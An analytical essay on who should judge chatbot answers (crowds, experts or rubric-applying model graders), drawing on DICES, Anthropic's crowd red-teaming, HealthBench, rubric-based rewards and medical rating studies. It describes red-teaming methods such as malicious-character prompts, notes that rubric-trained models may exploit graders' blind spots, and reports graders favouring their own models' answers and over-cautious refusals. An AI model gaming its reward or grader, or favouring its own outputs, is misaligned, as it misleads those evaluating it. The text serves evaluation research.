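Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, apply this reasoning to conversational safety. Their main set contains 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, with a mix of ages and ethnic groups, to rate every conversation, whereas most projects use three to five raters per conversation. They removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and other policy violations. If a rater answered "yes"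 to any question, the researchers counted that rater as judging the conversation unsafe.

Raters often disagreed, and Aroyo and colleagues treat much of the disagreement as information about how different people experience the same remark. If 40 of the 104 raters found a joke degrading, a majority vote would record it as safe, even if most of the 40 belonged to the group the joke was about. The dataset therefore keeps every vote along with the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity, so developers can see who objected. The researchers acknowledge they can't always tell a sincere difference of opinion from a careless answer.

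A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's verdict was "safe". The reverse happened in 4%.

The 30% of all conversations in which the crowd seemed to miss a danger may include some where the crowd and the experts simply had different ideas of what "unsafe" means. The experts worked in-house and helped write the rules for raters, so their expertise was partly in the company's own policy. One of the questions was whether the chatbot had promoted brands or celebrities, and a rater who sees nothing unsafe in praise for a brand hasn't overlooked a fact. The comparison does not show how many of the disagreements were of this kind and how many were missed dangers.

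Nearly 22% of the conversations were about race and 14% about politics, but only 7%, or roughly 25, were about medicine. The case for asking a varied public is strong for racist jokes but much weaker for drug doses. Raters could indicate on the form whether they were familiar with the topic, which partly addressed this.

Users are the authority on whether they trust an answer, but not necessarily on whether they should. Experts may struggle with such questions too. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which compares lay, expert and model ratings of emotional support, reports that two experts agreed well on how far 60 replies soothed the user (kappa 0.80), but much less on how far the replies endorsed the user's position (0.40).

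### Crowds that look for failures

Lay people can also search for harmful outputs. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make a chatbot behave badly. At each turn, the chatbot offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, workers rated how successful they had been. They produced 38,961 attacks, far more than a small group of specialists could have written by hand in the same time.

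In a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Most people can recognise these without training, although they may not agree on how bad an example is. When three reviewers rated the same attacks as the original workers, agreement on a five-point scale of success was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

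Anthropic trained a reward model on the workers' choices, then used it to train chatbots to be less harmful. The larger of these chatbots were harder to attack according to the reward model's scores, but the workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size. The scores are weaker evidence because the chatbots were trained to maximise them and because the reward model learned from the same crowd's judgments.

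The crowd's attacks were also less varied than its size suggests. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of them. Some workers, who earned more by finishing more tasks, reused a template and changed only a word or two. Anthropic's own staff found that asking the model to play a malicious character was a successful type of attack, but it was missing from the published data.

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that their crowd workers lacked specialist knowledge. Some workers asked the model how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a dangerous reply from a useless one. The researchers suggested bringing in organisations with the relevant expertise, or letting workers flag conversations that needed expert judgement.

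A lack of knowledge may also have limited what the crowd thought to ask. The models had been trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attempts to get them to write malicious programs. They thought more domain experts might have tried it.

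## The case for expert-written criteria applied by a model

Chatbots now produce far more outputs than experts or lay raters can read. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Supporters of a third approach want experts to write grading criteria in advance. For example, a physician lists what a good answer to a question contains and what would make one dangerous, and an automated grader then checks any number of answers against that rubric.

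The approach assumes that writing the criteria takes more expertise than checking them. A reader needs medical training to know that advice about a sore knee should mention warfarin, but anyone can check whether an answer mentions it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires that a person or a model be able to check each criterion without knowing the field. When Szymanski and colleagues asked GPT-4 which answer was better overall, it often disagreed with the experts. A rubric replaces that broad question with several narrow ones.

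### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The 5,000 conversations came partly from language models and partly from people trying to make models fail. They cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages.

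Each conversation stops at a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for every conversation. As HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains, a criterion might name a fact that the reply should include or ask it to avoid technical jargon. There are 48,562 different criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Each one has a number of points, which is negative if it describes something the reply should not do. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the most points a reply could earn:

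score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

An invented rubric for the man with the sore knee shows how this works. Answer A, as before, recommends ibuprofen, and answer B recommends paracetamol and a call to the pharmacist. A new answer, C, warns him against ibuprofen but suggests naproxen, which carries the same risk.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
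| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | +10 | no | no | yes |
| Tells him to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking a painkiller | +6 | no | yes | no |
| Uses plain language | +4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Recommends an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen or naproxen | −8 | yes | no | yes |
| **Score** | | −4/20 = −0.20 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 6/20 = 0.30 |

The lay rater in the earlier example preferred answer A, which comes last here. A physician had to write the four lines, but nobody with medical training had to read the three answers. If answer C left out the naproxen, its score would rise to 14/20, or 0.70.

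The points also show how much each mistake matters, unlike a label such as "A is better". Averaging can still hide a dangerous reply among many good ones. To address this, The Decoder reports, OpenAI measured how good a model's worst responses are and published a smaller set of only highly validated criteria.

Physicians' unaided answers scored lowest in OpenAI's trials, even though physicians had written the test. They could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but by April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians. OpenAI cautions that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. Listing ten things an answer should contain may also be easier than fitting all ten into a reply. Or a physician may leave some out on purpose because a worried patient can't absorb them, in which case the rubric rewards thoroughness more than good practice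 would.

A later version, HealthBench Professional, appeared in April 2026 and tests work that clinicians do themselves. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in the trade publication Becker's. Physicians wrote the conversations this time, and the scoring involved several levels of physician review. OpenAI again claims that its model outperforms physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians had unlimited time and web access, so haste is unlikely to explain their lower scores.

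### From a score to a training reward

A developer can also train a model with the same kind of score, using the grader's score for each new answer in place of a reward model's.

OpenAI tried this with safety rules before it built HealthBench. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wrote rules such as "refusals should not be judgmental" and had a language model check answers against them. The model they trained with these checks reached an F1 score of 97.1 on safety behaviour, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. They argue that raters without precise instructions can make a model overcautious, and that a company may have to pay for new labels whenever its idea of safe behaviour changes. Rewriting a rule is much cheaper. But these rules describe how a model should behave, which the company decides, so the result doesn't show that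 the method works for pharmacology.

Gunjal and colleagues tested it on medicine and science. Their reward is a weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Unlike HealthBench, they phrase mistakes positively ("avoids recommending an anti-inflammatory drug") and give points for avoiding them. With the knee rubric rewritten this way, answers A, B and C would score 4/28, 18/28 and 14/28, which leaves their order unchanged. However, a reply that recommended nothing would earn 8 of the 28 points, so this phrasing gives some credit to evasive answers.

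The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which wrote 16 answers to each question for GPT-4o-mini to score. They also tried handing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights. In one experiment they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the model trained on | Score on HealthBench |
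|---|---|
| Expert answers, by imitation | 20.4% |
| Grader's rating, with no further help | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics raised the score by about 11 points over the grader's unaided rating. A model with a good reference answer wrote rubrics that worked about as well as the physicians', so experts may be able to write one ideal answer and have a model write the rubric from it. When the model wrote rubrics without the reference answer, the score fell by nearly four points. According to the paper's text, even these rubrics did significantly better than rating against a reference answer, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points.

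GPT-4o-mini gave both the training rewards and the final scores in this research, so the trained model may have learned what this grader accepts as well as how to give better medical answers. In a separate experiment on science questions, rubric training raised scores on GPQA's multiple-choice questions by up to 7% relative to training on unaided ratings. The answer key for those questions doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, so some of the improvement was probably real.

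Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. A key shows only whether the final answer is right, and a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning in mathematics, and research in which combining rubrics with answer keys worked better than using either alone.

### How closely graders match experts

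Even a good rubric is of little use if the grader misapplies it, so OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading decisions with physicians' decisions on the same criteria. It reported a macro F1 of 0.709, close to the agreement between physicians.

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for how well the grader identifies criteria that an answer meets and one for criteria that it fails. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that both scores count equally, however rare either verdict is. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time in OpenAI's validation data. A grader that marked everything as met would be right 77% of the time on such data, but its macro F1 would be only 0.435.

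Suppose instead that a grader agrees with the physicians on 68 of the 77 criteria they consider met and 12 of the 23 they consider unmet. Its F1 scores are 0.87 for met criteria and 0.55 for unmet criteria, which average 0.709. This invented grader matches OpenAI's figure but misses 11 of the 23 failures. Many other combinations also give 0.709, so GPT-4.1 may catch more failures. Some of a grader's apparent mistakes are matters of opinion, because the physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases.

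The validation data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians but cover only 34 criteria, so they don't directly show how well the grader handles the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations. Those may be easier to grade, since "mentions warfarin" is more concrete than a general criterion, but some may depend on medical knowledge that the rubric's author took for granted.

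Other medical benchmarks have copied OpenAI's check on a smaller scale. For *LiveMedBench* (2026), two physicians and the grader judged 50 cases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used 159 answers and three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics, which better tests whether the criteria make sense to other people. The grader passes if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet with a smaller sample, because the interval is wider.

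Whether a grader seems as good as an expert can also depend on the comparison used. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians label short answers to questions from medical students' flashcards as correct or incorrect. Nine language models graded the same answers. On the 200 questions that every physician rated, two physicians agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.612. When the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average rose to 0.709, because a majority is more consistent than any one member. (HealthBench's 0.709 is a different statistic.) The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the physicians' majority. That is higher than the average agreement between two physicians, but slightly lower than the average physician's agreement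 with the majority, which is the fairer comparison.

The same problem affects the most favourable result for graders, in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Across 21 aspects of empathy in 200 conversations, pairs of experts had a median kappa of 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60 and crowdworkers 0.33, but both were compared with the middle rating of three experts, which raises their scores a little. The model was still much closer to the experts than the crowd was. It also tended to agree with experts where they agreed with each other, such as on whether the supporter had asked questions or given advice. Readers can answer such questions by pointing to specific words, which is a reason to write criteria about visible features of the text.

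The model did worst at judging whether a reply dismissed the other person's feelings, with a kappa of 0.17, while pairs of experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. This is one of the more harmful failures on the list, so a good median can hide a weakness on an important criterion. A model that copies experts' ratings also copies the ways they differ from the people seeking support. The researchers had ratings from those people for nine aspects, and on six of them the crowd came closer to those ratings than the experts did, though the researchers suspect that the crowd and the support seekers both simply rated generously.

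Older models did worse when they had to apply experts' written guidelines. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 the guidelines that human experts had followed when labelling texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The four models without built-in reasoning matched the experts' labels 64 to 69% of the time on average when they answered directly. Accuracy was 83 to 87% on one legal task but only 43 to 47% on the other. Asking these models to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy slightly. The researchers didn't measure how often another expert would have matched the labels, so some of the tasks may be hard for anyone.

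A model's accuracy as a grader also depends on what it has to look for. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Diekmann and colleagues in which five open models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The models matched clinicians' labels 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 68.2% on whether it left something out and 70.0% on how much harm it could do. Serious problems were rare in the data, so the high figure partly reflects how often "no problem" was correct. The low figure for omissions is the best argument for detailed rubrics. To notice that something is missing, a grader must know what belongs in the answer, and a criterion such as "warns about bleeding" supplies that knowledge. The grader in the colonoscopy study, which missed many wrong answers, had the hospital's instructions but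 no list of criteria for each question.

Another experiment in the review suggests that written guidance helps. GPT-4o rated medical answers on a scale from 0 to 3, and with a basic prompt its ratings differed from a clinician's by an average of 1.20 points. The difference fell to 0.94 when the researchers added examples and to 0.62 when they added scoring guidelines. But they had only 94 sets of answers and one reviewer, and they improved the prompt over several rounds, so the gain might be smaller on new answers.

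Model graders are also poor substitutes for a careful physician because they tend to favour their own answers and rarely decline to judge. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than graders from other model families did. OpenAI's use of GPT-4.1 to grade OpenAI's models carries this risk, although a narrow yes-or-no criterion probably leaves less room for favouritism than a general verdict. The typical physician declined to judge about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% to the hardest, while seven of the nine models declined at most 0.51% of the time and the best one never did. A developer therefore can't rely on a grader to pass difficult cases to an expert.

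### Correct rankings on the wrong scale

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, found that a grader can put answers in nearly the right order and still give nearly all of them the wrong score. They used GPT-4o-mini to assess how far chatbots would help someone misuse chemistry or biology, scoring two kinds of record from 0 to 100. One kind was a conversation in which an automated attacker pressed a chatbot over five rounds, and a higher score meant that the chatbot resisted better. The other was a single answer to a risky technical question, and a higher score meant a more harmful answer, based on how complete and usable it was and whether it went beyond public sources.

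Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 records of each kind without seeing the grader's scores or the chatbots' names. They agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harm. The researchers compared the grader with the experts' average using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two judges put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Rho was 0.777 for resistance and 0.627 for harm. But on average, the grader scored resistance 23.8 points higher than the experts did, and harm 18.4 points higher.

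The grader's errors on resistance made chatbots look safer than the experts thought they were, while its errors on harm made answers look more dangerous.

A developer can tolerate such errors when comparing two chatbots' resistance, but not when applying a pass mark. Suppose a company requires a resistance score of 70, and experts would give three chatbots 50, 60 and 75. A grader that adds 24 points to each would give them 74, 84 and 99. It would rank them correctly but pass all three, while the experts would pass only one. If the company instead blocks any answer with a harm score above 50, a grader that adds 18 points will block answers that the experts would score between 32 and 50.

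Subtracting the average error doesn't solve the problem, because the error grew as the grader's own verdicts got worse:

| Grader's verdict on the conversation | Number | Average excess over the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 31 | 17 points |
| Borderline | 11 | 31 points |
| Unsafe | 8 | 40 points |

Subtracting 24 points from every score would still leave the conversations that the grader called unsafe about 16 points too high. A company could apply a different correction to each group, but eight conversations are too few to estimate one well. The researchers also estimate that 95% of the grader's individual resistance scores fall between 28 points below the experts' scores and 75 points above them. For harm, they fitted a curve to the experts' scores and used it to adjust the 12 chatbots' averages, which fell from 69–78 to 52–56. They conclude that the grader is fit to rank models but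 not to measure absolute risk.

Even the rankings need some care. On average, GPT-4o-mini scored the harm in other GPT models' answers 7.9 points higher than five alternative graders did, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points higher for other model families. The 12 chatbots' unadjusted average harm scores spanned less than nine points, so this difference could change their order. GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, and a current grader might do better on both counts.

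Yes-or-no criteria avoid part of the problem with scales, but weapons are still hard to grade. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) has up to seven yes-or-no questions for each of 1,235 attempts, in English and Korean, to get dangerous help from a chatbot. Two people checked 1,489 of the resulting verdicts and agreed at a kappa of 0.874. The researchers then compared 24 grader configurations with these human labels. The best F1 for any single grader was 0.891 on political violence but only 0.807 on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, the lowest of the four subject areas.

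Lee and colleagues describe their annotators as red teamers, and red teaming doesn't require training in chemistry or biology. If the annotators sometimes misjudged a technical answer, the grader may have been right in some cases where it was marked wrong, or both may have missed the same danger. The gap between weapons and political violence therefore doesn't reliably measure the graders' ability.

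Some graders also refused to judge some of the material. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 of any single grader, 0.824, but gave verdicts on only 77.4% of the items, while o4-mini scored 0.823 and judged every item. The researchers chose a majority vote of three models, which reached 0.831. They picked this panel from 2,024 possible ones using the same human labels they used to score it, so the figure is probably a little high. The panel that did best on the original English prompts fell from 0.882 to 0.754 on prompts adapted to Korean settings, which suggests that developers have to validate a grader again for each new use.

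### Errors that the rubric's author did not foresee

The main objection to this approach is that a rubric covers only what its author thought of. The four lines about the sore knee don't mention that regular use of paracetamol can also strengthen warfarin's effect. An answer could score 20 out of 20 by giving the warning and referring the man to his pharmacist in plain language, even if it then told him to take the maximum dose of paracetamol every day for a month. A physician might well notice the problem, but this approach doesn't have physicians read the answers.

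Training makes such gaps more serious. A model trained on a rubric earns points for meeting the listed criteria and loses none for mistakes the rubric doesn't list. If longer and more confident advice scores higher, the model may make more unlisted mistakes as its score rises. The same can happen with a reward model, but a rater can react to any mistake they notice in an answer, whereas a rubric's author has to foresee the mistake before the answer exists.

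Gunjal and colleagues found some evidence for the objection. They trained a model using the same generic criteria for every question, such as "response contains correct information", and it did worse than models trained using rubrics written for each question. They attribute this to the generic criteria missing common ways of failing. This shows that a vague rubric works poorly, but they did not measure how many serious errors a detailed rubric leaves out.

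Supporters can reply that raters' labels also have gaps. A physician rating answers in a hurry may overlook a drug interaction, while one writing a rubric has time to look things up and consult colleagues. When someone finds a gap in the rubric, the developer can add a criterion and have the grader rescore every old answer. Correcting thousands of old labels would require new raters to judge the answers again.

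A grader can also use a rubric as guidance and add its own judgment, as in the version by Gunjal and colleagues where the grader gave one overall rating. A capable model might then mark down the advice about a month of paracetamol even though the rubric doesn't mention it. But this only works for errors the grader can recognise by itself, and expert-written criteria were supposed to make the grader's own medical knowledge less important.

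A developer can add a missing criterion only if somebody discovers the gap. An answer with an unlisted error can still score perfectly, so the developer has to pay experts to read some of the highest-scoring answers. In medicine, complaints from patients and physicians may expose a few of the remaining gaps, but a developer can't wait for that kind of feedback about help with a biological weapon.

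## What lay raters miss in medical answers

Medicine has the most direct evidence on what lay raters overlook, because several research teams have had both physicians and lay people judge the same chatbot answers. Lay people usually judged the answers more favourably than physicians did, but part of the difference may come from the questions. The researchers often asked physicians whether an answer was accurate or harmful and asked lay people whether it was clear or trustworthy.

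### Ratings of Google's first medical models

Google researchers made Med-PaLM, an early language model for medical questions, by tuning a general model, Flan-PaLM, on 40 examples with answers from clinicians. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) took 140 questions of the kind the public asks, such as how serious hepatitis A is, and collected answers from clinicians, Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM. Nine clinicians in the United States, Britain and India judged the answers without knowing the source, with one rater per answer.

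Med-PaLM's answers agreed with medical consensus 92.9% of the time, as often as the clinicians' answers and far more often than Flan-PaLM's (61.9%). The share of answers that omitted important information fell from 47.2% for Flan-PaLM to 15.1% for Med-PaLM. But 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained something incorrect or inappropriate, compared with 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's and 1.4% of the clinicians'. A rater who judged only how complete the answers seemed would have seen a large improvement and missed the wrong content.

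Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, tested the next version, Med-PaLM 2, on the same 140 questions. Physicians from a pool of 15 answered 12 questions about each response, including how severe and how likely any harm would be. Six lay raters in India, aged 18 to 44, were asked only whether the response directly addressed the question and how helpful it was.

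| Share of answers | Med-PaLM | Med-PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Physicians:** agrees with consensus | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| **Physicians:** no potential harm | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| **Physicians:** no important content missing | 85.0% | 88.1% |
| **Physicians:** no inaccurate or irrelevant content | 81.4% | 90.0% |
| **Lay raters:** directly addresses the question | 73.6% | 89.3% |
| **Lay raters:** extremely helpful | 17.1% | 64.3% |

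Lay raters found nearly four times as many extremely helpful answers from the newer model as from the older one, while physicians saw almost no change in harm. The physicians found significant improvements on only three of their 12 questions, all about recalling facts and reasoning.

Lay raters may have been responding to length, since the median answer grew from about 566 characters to 794. The ratings of the older model also came from the 2022 study, so a change in the raters or their standards could explain part of the jump. Physicians had already judged 94% of the older model's answers harmless, which left little room for improvement.

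Comparing answers side by side brought out a clearer preference among physicians. Singhal and colleagues also showed them pairs of answers to 1,066 questions, one from Med-PaLM and one from Med-PaLM 2, and asked which was worse in various ways. The physicians said that Med-PaLM omitted more important information in 42.7% of pairs and Med-PaLM 2 in 14.0%. They considered Med-PaLM more likely to cause harm in 35.1% of pairs and Med-PaLM 2 in 14.8%. The larger sample also helped make the preference clearer.

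In one comparison, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 answered a question about the best cure for typhoid. Med-PaLM wrote that typhoid has no cure but that antibiotics can treat it. Med-PaLM 2 called antibiotics the best treatment and added that patients should finish the full course. Physicians judged Med-PaLM's answer more likely to cause harm. A lay reader might well prefer Med-PaLM 2's answer too, because it gives more help, so lay ratings of helpfulness and medical ratings of harm can sometimes favour the same answer.

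Singhal and colleagues wrote 240 questions to draw out harmful or biased answers. Physicians judged the risk of harm to be low in 79.4% of Med-PaLM's answers and 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's. Lay raters did not judge these answers, although dangerous errors were most common in them.

### Lay trust in inaccurate answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how lay people react to answers that physicians have already judged for accuracy. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where patients ask doctors questions, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians then marked whether all the information in each GPT-3 answer was accurate, as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 44% of the answers as low accuracy.

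In the most relevant experiment, 96 people recruited through Prolific read ten questions and one answer to each. The answers came from 30 written by doctors, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy GPT-3 answers. Participants did not know the source of each answer. They judged whether it was valid, then rated its other qualities from 1 to 5 while imagining they had asked their own doctor.

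| Lay participants' ratings | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

If rating an answer "not valid" counts as flagging an error, the participants flagged 13% of GPT-3's doubtful answers (sensitivity) and 5% of the rest (false alarm rate). A developer who relied on them to screen these answers would have missed most of the doubtful ones.

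The difference between 13% and 5% was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in trust and completeness between the two sets of GPT-3 answers, although all of them favoured the more accurate answers. The results show that participants accepted most low-accuracy answers, but with only 30 answers in each set, the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two sets apart.

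"Low accuracy" is also a broad label. The researchers gave three points for each "yes", two for "maybe" and one for "no", and put any answer with nine points or fewer out of 12 in the low group. An answer with three "maybe" verdicts and one "yes" therefore counted as low accuracy. "Maybe" meant that the information was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation, so a lay person who accepted such an answer had not necessarily overlooked a false statement.

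The physicians may have been too harsh and put some answers in the low group partly because they knew that a model had written them. Three of the four also rated the doctors' replies, again knowing the source, and gave GPT-3 significantly lower scores for accuracy than the doctors. Six other physicians rated both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference.

The comparison with doctors is weaker still. HealthTap doctors often wrote hurriedly, with typing errors and unfinished sentences, and lay participants found their replies harder to understand than GPT-3's. Participants may have preferred GPT-3's answers because they were easier to read. The four physicians' verdicts were used to sort only the GPT-3 answers into high and low accuracy, so the doctors' 30 replies were not all known to be good.

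Even so, a lay reader could misjudge an answer. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Its answer is short, cautious and grammatical, and gives a lay reader no reason to suspect that it recommends considering the wrong operation.

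Shekar and colleagues warn that participants were willing to follow potentially harmful advice. Their physicians rated accuracy, completeness and how definite each answer was, but not harm, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advice was dangerous. In another experiment, participants gave high-accuracy GPT-3 answers a trust score of 4.55 when told they came from a doctor, and 4.10 when the label said "AI". On these figures, the label affected trust more than physician-rated accuracy did, since the difference in trust between high- and low-accuracy answers was only 0.20 points.

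### Different questions for different raters

Each of these comparisons changes two things at once, the rater and the question. Suppose physicians rate an answer's accuracy and lay people rate how far they trust it. The difference between their scores has two parts:

observed gap = (physicians on accuracy − lay people on accuracy) + (lay people on accuracy − lay people on trust)

Part of the difference between expert and lay ratings comes from medical training, and a developer choosing raters wants to know the size of that part. The rest comes from asking the two groups different questions. Researchers can't tell how large either part is without asking lay people about accuracy.

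In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a short answer to each of 30 posts from r/AskDocs, an online forum for medical questions. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote each one. The physicians were mostly still in specialist training, and the lay raters were about 25 years old on average. The two groups answered entirely different rating questions.

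| Question | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physicians:** completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 | 1.21 |
| **Physicians:** medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 | 0.54 |
| **Physicians:** appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 0.54 |
| **Physicians:** potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 | 0.35 |
| **Physicians:** logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 | 0.08 |
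| **Lay people:** clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 | 0.71 |
| **Lay people:** ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 | 0.37 |
| **Lay people:** trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.15 |

How far physicians and lay people separated the models depended heavily on what the researchers asked them. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians clearly separated the models, while lay people rated them all favourably with little separation. That is true of trust, but lay people separated the models more sharply on whether an answer gave clear steps than physicians did on accuracy, and both groups ranked the models in the same order on those questions. Physicians hardly separated the models on logical consistency.

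The wording of the lay form also matters, because the form explained trustworthiness as whether an answer sounds "reliable and believable". Its example of an untrustworthy answer was a claim that herbal tea cures heart attacks. A lay rater who gave a high score to a convincing but wrong answer would have been following the instructions. Physicians might have scored that answer highly too if they had used the same form.

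The researchers also checked whether lay people placed more trust in the individual answers that physicians rated as more accurate. The correlation was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT, and only Gemini's was statistically significant. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand (correlations of −0.37 and −0.38).

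These figures are uncertain because each rests on 30 answers, and the researchers calculated 45 such correlations, of which two or three would look significant by chance. Inconsistent ratings also limit how high a correlation can go. The intraclass correlation was 0.49 for the five physicians' average rating and 0.50 for the ten lay people's. Even if both groups had the same underlying opinions, their scores would correlate at only about √(0.49 × 0.50), or 0.49. The figure for Gemini is therefore close to the highest one could expect. The figures for Claude and ChatGPT are well below it, which suggests that how believable an answer sounds to any rater is a poor guide to its accuracy.

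### The same question for every rater

Researchers can remove the problem by giving everyone the same form. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, did so with 70 medication questions that health professionals had sent to an advice service at Hannover Medical School in Germany. For each question, three evaluators compared the service's original reply with an answer from ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. They rated the quality of each answer, chose the better one and noted whether either contained factual errors.

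The paper calls the evaluators "beginner", "advanced" and "expert", but all three were doctors. The beginner had one year of professional experience and was training in internal medicine and clinical toxicology. The study therefore has no lay rater and compares only doctors with different amounts of medical experience.

| | Beginner (1 year) | Advanced (4 years) | Expert (23 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
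| Preferred the service's reply | 69 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Flagged a factual error by ChatGPT | 32 of 70 | 23 of 70 | 39 of 70 |
| Flagged a factual error by the service | 4 of 70 | 5 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

The three doctors agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha 0.943), but much less on which answers contained errors (0.486). The expert flagged errors in 16 more ChatGPT answers than the advanced evaluator, a doctor with four years' experience, who therefore failed to flag at least 16 answers that the expert considered wrong. If the researchers had asked only which answer was better, they would not have seen this difference between the doctors.

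Krichevsky and colleagues write that error detection reflected expertise, as expected. The expert flagged the most errors, but the beginner flagged nine more ChatGPT answers than the advanced evaluator. The study had only one person at each level, so it can't separate the effect of experience from that of personal strictness. The expert also flagged more than twice as many of the service's replies as either colleague. The expert could have noticed more errors or applied a higher standard, and there is no independent answer key to determine which.

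The evaluators may also have judged ChatGPT too harshly. All three had co-written the paper, and they recognised ChatGPT's answer in 209 of 210 cases, even though the researchers had removed obvious clues. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models. The disagreement among the doctors matters more here because it concerns people's ability to notice errors.

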